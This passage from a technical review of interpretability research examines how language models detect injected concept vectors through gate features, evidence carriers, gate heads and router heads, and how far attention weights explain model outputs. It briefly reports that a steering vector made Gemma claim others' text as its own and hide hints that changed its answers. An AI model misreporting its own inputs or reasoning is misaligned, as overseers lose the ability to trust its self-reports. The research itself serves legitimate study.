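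$$v_c = (v_c \cdot d)\, d + r_c$$

The swap test exchanged one part of a concept's vector with the same part of the vector for a concept from the other group. If $d$ carried the whole signal, swapping the part along $d$ should reverse the result, and swapping the remainder should leave it unchanged.

| Concept vector | Well-detected concepts | Poorly detected concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.1% | 8.8% |
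| Part along $d$ swapped | 39.0% | 34.2% |
| Remainder swapped | 44.4% | 32.8% |

Both parts matter about equally, so detection doesn't depend on $d$ alone. But the swap test doesn't rule out every single-direction explanation, because a "yes" direction that lies partly along $d$ and partly outside it would give the same pattern.

In a more convincing experiment, Macar and colleagues took pairs of well-detected concepts and injected the difference between their vectors, first in one direction and then in the opposite one. If one injection pushes the model towards "yes" along a given direction, the other pushes it away. Yet in 23.3% of pairs, both injections triggered detection, compared with 3.2% for pairs of poorly detected concepts. A simple push towards "yes" can't explain this, so Gemma must be responding to the size of some changes as well as their direction.

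### Evidence carriers and gate features

To find where Gemma detects changes injected into its activations, Macar and colleagues replaced the output of one MLP or attention layer at a time with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing the output of the MLP in layer 45, about 70% of the way through the network, had the largest effect, lowering detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. This MLP was also the only component whose output significantly raised detection when the team copied it from an injected run into a normal one. They call MLPs at this depth necessary and sufficient for detection, but the model still detected about 62% as many injections without this layer's response to them.

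They then used transcoders to split the MLPs' outputs into features, and direct logit attribution to select the 200 features that most strongly promoted "No" over "Yes". They called these gate features. (They are unrelated to the gate heads that Zou and colleagues describe, which are attention heads.) Gate features are most active when there is no injection. Injecting a vector suppresses them, and injecting its negative often does too. The top-ranked gate feature responds to text just before an emphatic "no", as in "say no" or "oh no".

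The injection reaches the gates through evidence carriers, features in the layers just after the injection. Each carrier becomes more active as the injection grows stronger in a direction it responds to, and this activity suppresses the gates. In an example with invented numbers, one carrier has an activation of $\max(0, s)$ and another of $\max(0, -s)$, where $s$ is the strength of the injection along some direction. Let the gate's activation be

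$$g = \max\bigl(0,\; 10 - 2\max(0, s) - 2\max(0, -s)\bigr)$$

The gate $g$ is 10 without an injection and falls to 2 at an injection strength of 4 or −4. Two carriers that each respond to one direction therefore let the gate respond to a change in either direction, which a single transcoder feature could not do.

Some carriers are specific to a subject, such as one that responds to geological terms and helps detect "granite". Others respond to interjections or changes of tone in informal writing. Macar and colleagues identified 441,000 carriers in total. When they reset all the carriers of the top-ranked gate to their normal activations during an injection, the gate's activation roughly doubled.

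The table shows how the detection rate changed when the team reset features during an injection or copied the features' activations from an injected run into a normal one. The injection had suppressed the gate features, so resetting them means turning them back up.

| Features | Reset during an injection | Copied into a normal run |
|---|---|---|
| 200 gate features | 39.5% → 10.1% | Up to 25.1% |
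| 441,000 evidence carriers | 38.6% → 13.8% | About 10.5% |
| 200 features that most promote "Yes" | No meaningful change | Near zero |

Gemma therefore seems to report an injection mainly because the injection suppresses its default "no", rather than because it promotes a "yes". The gates do not explain all of the behaviour, and the top-ranked gate's activation correlates only weakly (−0.23) with whether the model detects a concept. The texts that activate the gates also suggest that the gates promote "no" quite generally. Measuring how much an injection suppresses them during unrelated questions would help show how specific the mechanism is.

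Naming the injected concept relies on largely different mechanisms from detecting it. When the researchers wrote "Yes, I detect an injected thought" for the model and let it complete the sentence, it named the right concept 57.7% of the time. Resetting the gates lowered this only to 46.2%. Detection worked best when the concept was injected in the middle layers, while naming was more accurate when it was injected in later layers.

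### What removing attention did

Macar and colleagues found little sign that any one attention head matters. Replacing the output of an entire attention layer barely changed detection. They studied the 50 heads with the largest estimated influence using probes, rather than by removing single heads. They trained the probes on the residual stream before and after each head wrote to it, to separate concepts that the model detects from concepts that it misses. Adding a head's output changed the probes' accuracy by an average of −0.1 percentage points.

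The probes test whether a head adds information about which concepts the model detects, so they would miss a head that carries the same signal for every concept. Several layers could also perform the same function. A separate gradient-based analysis did find contributions from attention in layers 39 and 61, and the team concludes that attention layers help collectively but does not yet understand how.

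The experiment may also depend little on attention, because the vector is present at the position where the model begins its answer and the MLPs there can respond to it directly. In *Latent Introspection*, the injection ends before the question, so attention has to carry any evidence of it to the answer. A head that is unimportant in the Gemma experiment could be essential there.

### The role of post-training

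A model trained only to predict text does not seem able to detect injections. The base version of Gemma claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection and in about 40% of trials with one, so a low threshold for saying "yes" is not its only problem. The layer 45 MLP had no special effect in the base model, and the gate features responded much more weakly.

Macar and colleagues tested saved versions of OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model, to find when detection appears during training. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, the model gave many false alarms. It first detected changes with almost no false alarms after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

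They then trained the supervised version in several ways on the same 5,000 pairs. The scores below are the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, in percentage points.

| Further training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| A different loss that also contrasts the two responses | +14.3 |
| Imitating the preferred responses | −13.5 |
| DPO with the preferences assigned at random | +0.6 |
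| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

The effect evidently comes from the contrast between better and worse responses, since imitating the better ones did not help. The subject of the pairs mattered less. Training only on mathematics, which has nothing to do with injected thoughts, gave a score of +7.8. Macar and colleagues do not know why preference training has this effect. Preference training also can't fully explain Gemma's score, because applying DPO to Gemma's base model produced at most +4.6, compared with +38.2 for the official chat version.

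Other parts of post-training seem to suppress the ability. Chat models often learn to deny having thoughts or internal states. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests raised detection at a strength of 2 from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised false alarms from zero to 7.3%. Adding a single trained vector on every run raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points without increasing false alarms.

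The trained vector did not make the model better at reporting on itself in general. With it, Gemma recognised text that someone else had placed in its turn 16.1% of the time, down from 36.3%. It also became less likely to mention hints that had changed its answers. Macar and colleagues think the vector mostly makes the model more assertive, which would make it more likely both to report an injection and to claim someone else's words as its own.

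### Detection without knowing the content

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, that concept was "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. Wrong answers tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the injected concept was. If the models could partly identify the concept, their wrong answers should be related to it more often.

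The researchers also tried to change identification without changing detection:

- They replaced the model's "Ok" earlier in the conversation with the concept word. In Qwen, this raised correct identification by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by at most 11.4. Without an injection, the out-of-place word never caused a false alarm.
- They stopped the injection at the end of the user's turn. Detection hardly changed, but with injections from layer 50 onwards, Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often.
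- They measured when each guess appeared. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply. Correct ones came later, after about 43 words on average for injections at layer 35.

These results support the view that a model often outputs "yes" first and identifies the concept afterwards, as the continuing injection pushes it towards the concept's word. The evidence is weaker for injections in layers 20–40, where stopping the injection early did not significantly reduce mentions of the right concept. In those cases, the model could evidently recover the concept from cached states. Lederman and Mahowald point out that the effects of an injection can persist in the cache without the model recognising that an injection caused them.

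The circuit in Gemma suggests how detection can depend on the concept involved without identifying it. The evidence carriers include subject-specific features, and the model detects some concepts far more often than others. But many different carriers suppress the same gates, so a suppressed gate doesn't indicate which carriers suppressed it.

### Unusual states and introspection

A detector of this kind might react to any unusual state, whatever caused it. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note that earlier experiments included only normal trials and trials with injections. The model's state was therefore unusual exactly when someone had altered its activations, so its accuracy can't show which of the two it was reporting. They added trials in which the prompt, rather than an injection, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often classified these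 as injections, even when the instructions explained the difference.

The result shows that these models are poor at identifying the cause of an unusual state. They may still have access to the state itself, because a model could detect that a concept is oddly prominent but be wrong about how it got there. Singh and colleagues accept that the injection experiments demonstrate privileged access, meaning that the reports depend on something beyond the input text. Opus 4.1, the model with the best-known results, might do better, but they could not test it because outsiders cannot access its activations.

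Their main objection is that introspection, in the strong sense they use, requires a second-order representation, which is a representation about one of the model's other representations. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the length of a vector exceeded a threshold. It would detect many injections accurately without representing anything about its own states. Lindsey similarly requires that the model internally register a fact about its state before reporting it, and he acknowledges that his experiments provide only indirect evidence for this.

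The evidence carriers and gates form a more complicated detector than a threshold on length, but they too could work without any representation that means "this thought came from outside". Gemma's detection does meet the broader functional definition of self-referential computation. To support the stronger claim that Gemma has such a representation, researchers would need to find a component that responds when someone alters the activations, stays inactive when a prompt produces a similar state, and changes the model's report when they switch it off.

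## The heads that report where a change was made

If researchers inject a concept only into an earlier part of the prompt, attention has to carry the evidence to the position where the model begins its answer. Hahami and colleagues used this kind of injection in their test with ten sentences. Zou and colleagues limited the change to a single token and searched for the attention heads that let a model report it.

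### A test with ten positions

The prompt lists ten labeled candidate tokens, as in "TOKEN 0: assess TOKEN 1: explore", and the model must give the label of the token that received a concept vector, or "none" if no token did. An injected run and the matching clean run contain the same text. The model's answer is whichever of the eleven allowed replies has the highest logit at the first output position, so no second model has to interpret a free-form reply.

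With $v$ for the concept vector, scaled to length 1, the injection at position $p$ is

$$h_p \leftarrow h_p + \alpha \, \lVert h_p \rVert \, v$$

so the strength $\alpha$ gives the length of the added vector relative to the state that is already there. The team tried strengths from 1 to 8 at every layer and kept the most accurate setting for each model. Counting layers from zero, this was strength 3 at layer 3 in Qwen3-4B, 6 at layer 0 in LLaMA-3.1-8B, and 5 at layer 0 in Gemma-3-12B. These are drastic changes. At strength 6, if the vector is at right angles to the original state, the original accounts for only 1/37 of the squared length of the result. The injections also come very early, which leaves nearly the whole network to process them.

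The team used digits, letters and number words as labels, each in both the usual order and a shuffled order. With shuffled digits, the third candidate might be labelled "TOKEN 7". The table gives the averages over these six settings, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Model | Injected runs: right position | Clean runs: "none" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% (44–65%) | 89.4% (73–97%) |
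| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44.3% (27–72%) | 62.8% (13–97%) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% (39–84%) | 87.8% (50–100%) |

Guessing among the ten positions would give 10%, so all three models can use information about where the change happened. They are less reliable at recognising that nothing was changed. LLaMA's 13% comes from shuffled digits, where it answered "none" to only 4 of 30 clean prompts. It still located 35.7% of the injected positions there, but it named a position almost regardless of whether one had been changed, so its answers were not useful for detecting a change.

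To test whether the models were only noticing an odd word, Zou and colleagues left the activations unchanged and replaced a candidate with either the concept word or a random word. The models named the replaced position in 0.9% to 11.1% of trials, with no consistent advantage for the concept word. The random directions that the models failed to localise did not make them name a position noticeably more often than in clean runs. The rates with random directions and in clean runs were, respectively, 3.4% and 3.3% in Qwen, 24.9% and 30.0% in LLaMA, and 4.6% and 6.7% in Gemma.

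Zou and colleagues chose the 300 concepts in the main experiments through two rounds of screening. They first tested every eligible word in the vocabulary and kept the 3,000 that the models localised best, then tested those more thoroughly. They also took a comparison group of 100 words from the bottom of the 3,000. With ordered digits, Qwen found the right position for these words in 1.7% of trials, LLaMA in 21.0% and Gemma in 18.3%. Even these words had passed the first round, so most of the vocabulary would probably do no better.

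In Qwen, weak concepts did barely better than random directions (0.8%), which suggests that the model responds to certain directions rather than to concepts as such. This gap was larger in the other two models. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) tests how well OLMo 3 32B locates altered sentences. It pools equal numbers of concept vectors and random directions, so its comparisons should depend less on choosing favourable concepts.

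The vectors for LLaMA and Gemma may represent the identity of the concept word more than its meaning. The researchers extract each vector at the layer where they inject it, which is layer 0 for these two models. At that layer, the last token of the extraction prompt has received information about the word through only one attention layer.

### Heads that affect whether the model reports a change

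Zou and colleagues examined the residual stream at the last token of the prompt to decide where to look for heads. From the middle layers onwards, its state differs between trials in which the model will name a position and those in which it will answer "none". A few layers later, the states also form ten groups, one for each injection position. These groups become much clearer between two adjacent layers, and the team calls the later one the transition layer. It is layer 24 of 36 in Qwen, 17 of 32 in LLaMA and 29 of 48 in Gemma.

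They used a learned mask to select 32 heads, which they call gate heads, in the layers just before the transition. The outputs of these heads at the last position affect whether the model names any position at all. They trained one mask to turn reports on in clean runs by replacing the selected heads' outputs with those from an injected run. They trained a separate mask to turn reports off in injected runs by replacing the selected heads' outputs with those from a clean run.

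Both interventions worked on new concepts and new candidate tokens. Turning the gates off lowered the share of injected runs in which the model named a position from 62% to 19% in Qwen, 75% to 39% in LLaMA and 76% to 19% in Gemma. Turning them on in clean runs raised the share from 11% to 42%, 37% to 69% and 12% to 63%, respectively. Random sets of 32 heads from the same layers had smaller effects in the validation data. The team selected the heads using only ordered digits, but intervening on them also moved the answers in the expected direction in all five other label settings.

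Gate heads make up only 3% to 4% of each model's heads, but the search covered few layers. In LLaMA and Gemma, the 32 gate heads were a quarter of the 128 candidates. The team chose 32 because the effects of smaller sets did not differ clearly from those of random sets in all three models. The signal seems more likely to be spread over much of the middle layers than confined to a few specialised heads.

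The two masks share 18 heads in Qwen, 16 in LLaMA and 18 in Gemma. Independent random selection would give overlaps of about 5, 8 and 8. The overlap is good evidence that the searches found something about the heads themselves, although "gate head" refers to two partly different sets in each model.

### Heads that select the position

The team used a simpler test to find the heads that select a position. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its clean value and measured how often the model still named the right position. Replacing most heads made almost no difference. Accuracy dropped most for one or two heads in each model's transition layer, which the team calls router heads: heads 29 and 31 of layer 24 in Qwen, head 24 of layer 17 in LLaMA, and heads 1 and 11 of layer 29 in Gemma.

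An injection draws the router heads' attention to the token right after the altered one. In the prompt format above, this is usually the word "TOKEN" that introduces the next candidate. Some earlier head must have carried a trace of the change one position forward, but the router experiments do not identify it. A disturbance might stand out more at the next token than among ten different candidates, because the word there is nearly always the same. Gemma's stored confidence also sits at a token just after the text it concerns.

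To test whether this attention controls the answer, Zou and colleagues injected a vector at one candidate and forced the router heads to attend only to the token after a different candidate.

| Answer | Qwen3-4B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The position the router was forced to read | 63.2% | 70.0% | 36.0% |
| The position with the injection | 1.6% | 3.9% | 27.6% |
| Any other position | 2.3% | 8.2% | 5.5% |
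| "None" | 32.9% | 17.9% | 30.8% |

In Qwen and LLaMA, the answer mostly follows the router heads' attention, even though it now points to a candidate that nobody altered. The router heads therefore seem to copy a position's label or place in the list, and evidence of a change there mainly affects where they attend. The QK circuit here uses information about the model's internal state, while the OV circuit moves ordinary information about the text.

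The result is much weaker in Gemma. With both ordered digits and ordered number words, Gemma named the injected position more often than the one the router was reading (46.7% versus 35.5% for digits). Other components in Gemma must also carry the position, so its two router heads explain only part of the answer.

### Combining gates and routers

If gate heads control whether the model reports a change and router heads control which position it names, supplying only one of the two signals should have a predictable effect. To test this, the researchers took a clean run and replaced the outputs of one or both groups of heads with their outputs from injected runs. The table shows how often the model then named a position.

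| Outputs taken from an injected run | Qwen3-4B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| Router heads only | 14.1% | 42.7% | 9.8% |
| Gate heads only | 36.2% | 67.7% | 42.7% |
| Both | 50.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |

The router's signal has little effect without the gate's. The gate's signal has a large effect by itself, but adding the router's increases that effect by 6 to 19 percentage points. The router heads therefore also influence whether the model reports anything, and Zou and colleagues describe the two kinds of head as differing in their main roles.

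In the crossed experiment, the gate heads' outputs come from one run and the router heads' outputs from another. The injection is at a different position in each run, so the two signals conflict.

| Answer | Qwen3-4B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The router's position | 38.0% | 37.8% | 40.1% |
| The gate's position | 2.9% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| Each remaining position, on average | 1.1% | 4.1% | 2.0% |

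Most of the other answers were "none", except in LLaMA, where wrong positions were more common. When a model named any position, it was the router's about 76% of the time in Qwen, 51% in LLaMA and 66% in Gemma. LLaMA's lower figure is consistent with its tendency to name positions in clean runs. Every model named the router's position more often than the gate's in every label setting.

This is strong evidence that the gate heads contribute little to the choice of position. However, part of the separation comes from how the researchers selected the gate heads. While training the mask that turns reports on, they fixed the router heads' attention to the correct place. This put little pressure on the search to pick heads that help choose the position.

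Zou and colleagues also use the gating result to address Lindsey's requirement that a model register its state internally before reporting it. If the injection translated directly into a position label, supplying the router's signal should have been enough to produce a report, but it was not. This rules out direct translation, but the model could still be combining a simple threshold detector, of the kind Singh and colleagues describe, with a separate lookup of the position. Zou and colleagues describe their evidence as indirect.

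### Size against alignment

The models localise some concepts much better than others, even though every injected vector has the same relative length. The better-localised vectors might cause larger changes in the gate heads' inputs, or the heads might respond more strongly to changes of the same size. Both matter because an attention score is a dot product, so the effect of a key change depends on its length and its alignment with the query. For example, if a query has length 10, a key change of length 5 whose cosine with the query is 0.2 adds 5 × 10 × 0.2 = 10 to the dot product. A smaller change of length 4 with a cosine of 0.5 adds 4 × 10 × 0.5 = 20.

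To separate the two factors, Zou and colleagues first split the changes in each gate head exactly. With primes for values from the injected run and $\Delta$ for the injected value minus the clean one, the change in the score of position $t$ and the change in the head's output are

$$\Delta s_t = \frac{\Delta k_t \cdot q' + k_t \cdot \Delta q}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \Delta o = W_O \sum_t a'_t \, \Delta v_t + W_O \sum_t \Delta a_t \, v_t$$

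where $a_t$ is the attention weight. In each formula, the first term contains the changed keys or values, and the second contains the changed query or attention weights. Removing the key term hurt accuracy more than removing the query term. With ordered digits, it lowered Gemma's accuracy on well-reported concepts from 83.7% to 58.2%, while removing the query term lowered it only to 83.1%. In LLaMA, both effects were small (from 69.3% to 65.4% and 67.3%).

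The team then used singular value decomposition to split the key changes at the ten tokens after the candidates into components, each with a size, a direction that the query can match, and a pattern over the ten positions. The largest component accounts for 65% to 81% of the squared response. They also decomposed the value changes over the whole prompt. For values, alignment means how well the head's attention weights match a component's pattern over positions. The table compares well-reported concepts with the weak ones as a ratio of group averages. For values, it gives the range of ratios over the five largest components.

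| Well-reported concepts relative to weak ones | Qwen3-4B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the main key change | 1.22 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| How strongly the query reads it | 1.80 | 1.20 | 1.55 |
| Resulting score change at the right position | 5.31 | 1.76 | 2.34 |
| Size of the value changes | 1.12–1.22 | 1.04–1.08 | 1.09–1.18 |
| Alignment of attention with them | 1.49–3.85 | 1.13–1.48 | 1.37–2.90 |

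The queries are almost the same length in both groups, so the second row mainly reflects better alignment between the query and the key change. In Qwen, size and reading together explain a ratio of only about 2.3. The rest of the 5.31 is there because the response to a well-reported concept falls more consistently on the right position.

Alignment therefore separates the two groups better than size does, but size had little room to vary in this experiment. The researchers fixed the relative length of the injected vector for each model, so the key and value changes could differ in size only through later processing. Size might matter much more in a comparison of weak and strong injections of the same concept. The two kinds of alignment are also not independent evidence, because a head whose query aligns well with a key change will attend more to that position, which changes how its attention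 weights line up with the value changes there. The researchers did not test whether altering the alignment changes the reports, but they name this as a next step.

They did test whether the largest components of the value changes matter for the report. In injected runs, they subtracted the contribution of the five largest components from every gate head's output, then let the rest of the model run normally. The table gives accuracy on well-reported concepts with ordered digits.

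| Removed from the gate heads' output | Qwen3-4B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.3% | 69.3% | 83.7% |
| The five largest value components | 5.1% | 57.4% | 13.5% |
| All other value components | 44.6% | 67.1% | 81.2% |
| The entire change caused by the injection | 1.4% | 49.8% | 2.6% |

In Qwen and Gemma, a handful of output components per head carries nearly all of the useful signal. Without these components, the models mostly stopped naming any position, as expected if these heads affect whether a report occurs. The remaining components are an informative control because they make up a substantial share of the heads' changed output but hardly affect the answer.

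LLaMA, by contrast, still found the right position in half the trials after the researchers removed everything the injection had changed in these 32 heads' outputs. The heads came from the mask that turns reports on in clean runs, so they can produce reports without being necessary for them. Other routes in LLaMA evidently carry the signal too, so the description of how gate heads read a change covers less of the mechanism in this model.

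### Comparison with the MLP account

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* seems to give attention a much smaller role than MLPs. Much of the difference between the two teams' results probably comes from where they injected the vectors.

Macar and colleagues specify the layer and strength of their injection but not the token positions that receive it. They build on the protocol of Lindsey, who injects the vector while the model responds, and they contrast their design with that of *Latent Introspection*, in which newly generated tokens receive no vector. They also measure features at the last token of the prompt and find the evidence carriers concentrated in layer 38, right after the injection at layer 37. These details make it very likely that the vector is already present where the model begins its answer, and the MLPs there can process it directly. The model also doesn't have to report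 where the injection was, so it doesn't need anything like a router head.

The ten-position task is designed to require attention, so it is unsurprising that heads matter. The informative results are which heads matter and how the two groups differ.

| | Gemma 3 27B, MLP account | Three smaller models, attention account |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Was there an injection, and of what? | Was there an injection, and where? |
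| Place of the vector | Very likely includes the last prompt token | One of ten earlier tokens |
| Main components | Evidence carriers and gate features | Gate heads and router heads |
| Depth of the gates | From about 73% of the layers | About 40% to 65% of the layers |
| Least understood part | Attention | MLPs |

The two accounts could describe successive steps. In the middle layers, gate heads might bring evidence of a change to the last position, and MLPs in later layers might use it to suppress a default answer of "none". When Zou and colleagues replaced the outputs of gate heads, they let all later components recompute, so the effect on the answer may well have passed through such MLPs. But nobody has shown this sequence in a single model. Zou and colleagues did not study MLPs, and their Gemma model has 12 billion parameters, while the one in the other account has 27 billion.

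The two accounts also use the word "gate" in nearly opposite ways. Gate features promote "no" until an injection suppresses them, while gate heads promote a report when their outputs come from an injected run.

Zou and colleagues criticise the MLP account for relying on transcoders, which only approximate a model's computation, and on a language model to judge the replies. The first objection applies to the individual evidence carriers and gate features but not to the finding about layer 45, because Macar and colleagues obtained that by replacing the real MLP's output.

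The attention evidence in Gemma 3 27B is also less negative than the ablation evidence. Macar and colleagues found that stronger injections shift attention from the start of the text towards the injected tokens for several layers, but this happened for both the 20 best-detected and the 20 worst-detected concepts. In the gate heads of the smaller models, by contrast, well-reported concepts changed the attention scores more than poorly reported ones. The Gemma 3 27B figures are averages over all the heads in a layer, so they could hide a few selective heads.

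The two studies disagree more clearly about what the models respond to. Macar and colleagues describe a detector that responds to anomalies along many directions, often to both a vector and its negative. Zou and colleagues conclude from their failed injections of random vectors that the content of the vector matters, not just the presence of a disturbance. Both can be right if a detector responds to many directions that occur in normal processing but few of the far more numerous random ones. The studies also used very different injection layers and strengths, which could explain part of the difference.

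Attention heads can in principle respond to changes in either direction, as gate features do. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) examined models fine-tuned to report on an internal signal at a particular token. Under the strongest injections, some heads attended more to that token only when the change went in one direction, while others attended more when it went in either direction. These results come from two example models and from trials in which the models succeeded, so they show what training can produce rather than what ordinary chat models do.

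To connect the two accounts, researchers could run the ten-position task on Gemma 3 27B, which has public transcoders, and check whether an injection at an earlier token still suppresses the gate features at the end of the prompt. If it does, they could replace the outputs of the middle-layer gate heads with those from a run without the injection. The gate features should become active again if these heads supply the evidence of the injection, but not if it reaches the features by another route.

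## What attention weights leave out

An attention map shows how much weight a head gives to each position, usually as a grid or as highlighted words. People tend to read the highlighted words as the reason for the model's output. For the router heads, which attend to the token after an altered one, a map would mostly highlight the word "TOKEN", suggesting that the answer depends on a word that appears at almost every position.

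### The dispute over attention as explanation

The argument over what attention weights explain began with older networks. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and update a running state. A single attention layer then averaged these states into one vector, which the network used to make its prediction. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

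Neither held consistently. The rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance, where 1 means perfect agreement, averaged 0.37 on movie reviews but only about 0.1 on posts about hockey and baseball. For each text, they also searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed the output by no more than 0.01. The weights they found often barely overlapped with the original ones. In one negative review, the network attended strongly to "waste", yet moving the attention to "was" left the prediction essentially the same. The exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, where changing the attention did change the predictions, probably because a few words are strong evidence for the diagnosis.

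In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) argued that this search had too much freedom because it chose new weights separately for each text, independently of the part of the network that normally computes them. A review averages 179 words and the output is a single number, so many weightings will give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete alternative models to make the same predictions with different attention. They succeeded on all four datasets they tried, but on most of them the attention could not differ as much as the earlier search had suggested.

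They then tested whether the alternative weights were as useful as the original ones. They trained a simple network that processes each word separately and combines the results using weights supplied from outside. The table shows its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall (1 is perfect).

| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Movie reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.863 |
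| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Alternative attention model | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original weights evidently contain information about which words matter, even for a network that did not produce them. On a dataset about anemia, however, the alternative weights worked just as well. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can provide a plausible explanation, but that researchers should be cautious about treating it as the one faithful account of how a model reached its prediction.

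The figures from 2019 come from models with one attention layer, so they don't carry over to current language models, which have hundreds or thousands of heads. But the likely cause of the mismatch is also present in transformers. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with one whose states each contained a single word, the correlation on movie reviews rose to about 0.65. They suspect that attention weights are misleading when each state already combines information from many words, as a transformer's states do from the first layer on.

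Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head of GPT-2 and other models with up to 3 billion parameters. Attention to these tokens rose by 16–24%, but predictions in GPT-2 and the smallest LLaMA model did not improve. This is fairly weak evidence that attention is unimportant, because the increase was small in absolute terms (from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in that LLaMA model) and the researchers verified it only at a distance of five tokens. By contrast, forcing the router heads to attend elsewhere changed most of the answers in two models. The attention of particular heads can therefore control an answer even if average attention has little effect on it.

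### The size and direction of what a head copies

A head's output at position $t$ is $\sum_s A_{ts} W_O v_s$, so the contribution from position $s$ depends on the vector $W_O v_s$ as well as on the attention weight $A_{ts}$. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 gives a contribution of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 gives one of length 0.5. An attention map would show the first position as nine times as important, even though the second contributes more than five times as much.

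Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector, $\lVert A_{ts} W_O v_s \rVert$, instead of the weight alone. They studied BERT, an early transformer that reads a whole text at once rather than predicting the next token. Earlier researchers had noticed that many of BERT's heads attend heavily to a marker between two passages. Kobayashi and colleagues found that this marker contributes little, because its vectors tend to be shortest where its weights are largest (rank correlation −0.69). BERT also gives common words shorter vectors than rare ones, while its attention weights hardly depend on word frequency. Conversely, *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) shows tokens that receive little attention but have very long value vectors.

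Attention weights don't show the direction of the vector a head copies, which matters as much as its length. In the indirect-object task, name mover L9H9 and head L10H7 both attend to "Mary", so their attention maps look alike, but L9H9 raises the logit of "Mary" while L10H7 lowers it. Measuring the length of the copied vector wouldn't reveal this difference either.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, combine weight, length and direction in one measure:

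$$c_{ts} = A_{ts} \, \frac{\lVert W_O v_s \rVert}{\lVert o_t \rVert} \, \cos(W_O v_s,\, o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the output of the head or, to compare heads, of the whole attention layer. The contributions sum to 1, and a negative contribution means that the position opposes the output. Suppose that a head's vectors all lie along one line, with values of −0.5, 3 and 4 at three positions and weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The output is −0.3 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 1, so the contributions are −0.3, 0.9 and 0.4, and the position with the most attention is the only one that opposes the output.

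To test the measure, Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked the tokens in a text by importance, removed the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens from every layer, and recorded how much worse the model predicted the text. In all four models, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters, raw attention was the worst guide to which tokens mattered. Taking vector length into account helped, and adding direction helped most. Cunningham and Muça Cirone excluded tokens that resembled the first token of the text, because removing them harms predictions disproportionately and would have made the attention-based rankings look worse.

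Contribution weights take only a little extra arithmetic on a normal run, but they show only how much of the output came from each position, not what the output does. If L10H7 attends almost entirely to "love", then "love" has a contribution near 1 to the head's output, but we still need the unembedding matrix to see that this output lowers the logit of "love". A small contribution can also matter a lot if a later component reads that direction. None of these measures explains why the head attended to "love".

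### Reading a position is not reading a word

After the first layer, the vector at a position contains information from other positions, so a head that attends to a word may be reading something else stored there. In an extreme case, Gemma stores its confidence in an answer at a line break.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for inspecting what an attention head does across a wide range of texts. In one example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the text is about a trip to Zambia, and a middle-layer head attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase about having a real laugh. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written features for Zambia at the position of "a". When Luger and colleagues split the middle-layer head's attention score into pairs of features, the pair that contributed most was an Ivory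 Coast feature in the query and a Zambia feature in the key.

Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other African countries, the median attention was 0.27. The head therefore seems to attend when the two positions concern different countries, although the word "a" has nothing to do with countries. The researchers changed only the country in the query, so the evidence for the stored Zambia features comes from the attribution and the earlier head's output.

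Dangal and Shakya similarly conclude that punctuation tokens matter because of the information that accumulates in their hidden states. In their experiments, inserting commas at likely clause boundaries made predictions 40–80 tokens later less likely to deteriorate, but increasing the attention to existing punctuation did not help.

### Attention to the first token

The first token of a text cannot accumulate information in this way. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers through the Lens of Graph* (2025) points out that it can attend only to itself, although every later position can attend to it. In many models it still receives a large share of all attention. An attention sink is a token that has little content but receives very high attention. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), delimiters and words with little meaning can also become sinks.

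Sinks are useful because the softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1, so a head that finds no match still has to attend to something. If it attends to a token with a short value vector, it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that sinks also prevent too much mixing of information between positions, which would make the positions more alike with each layer.

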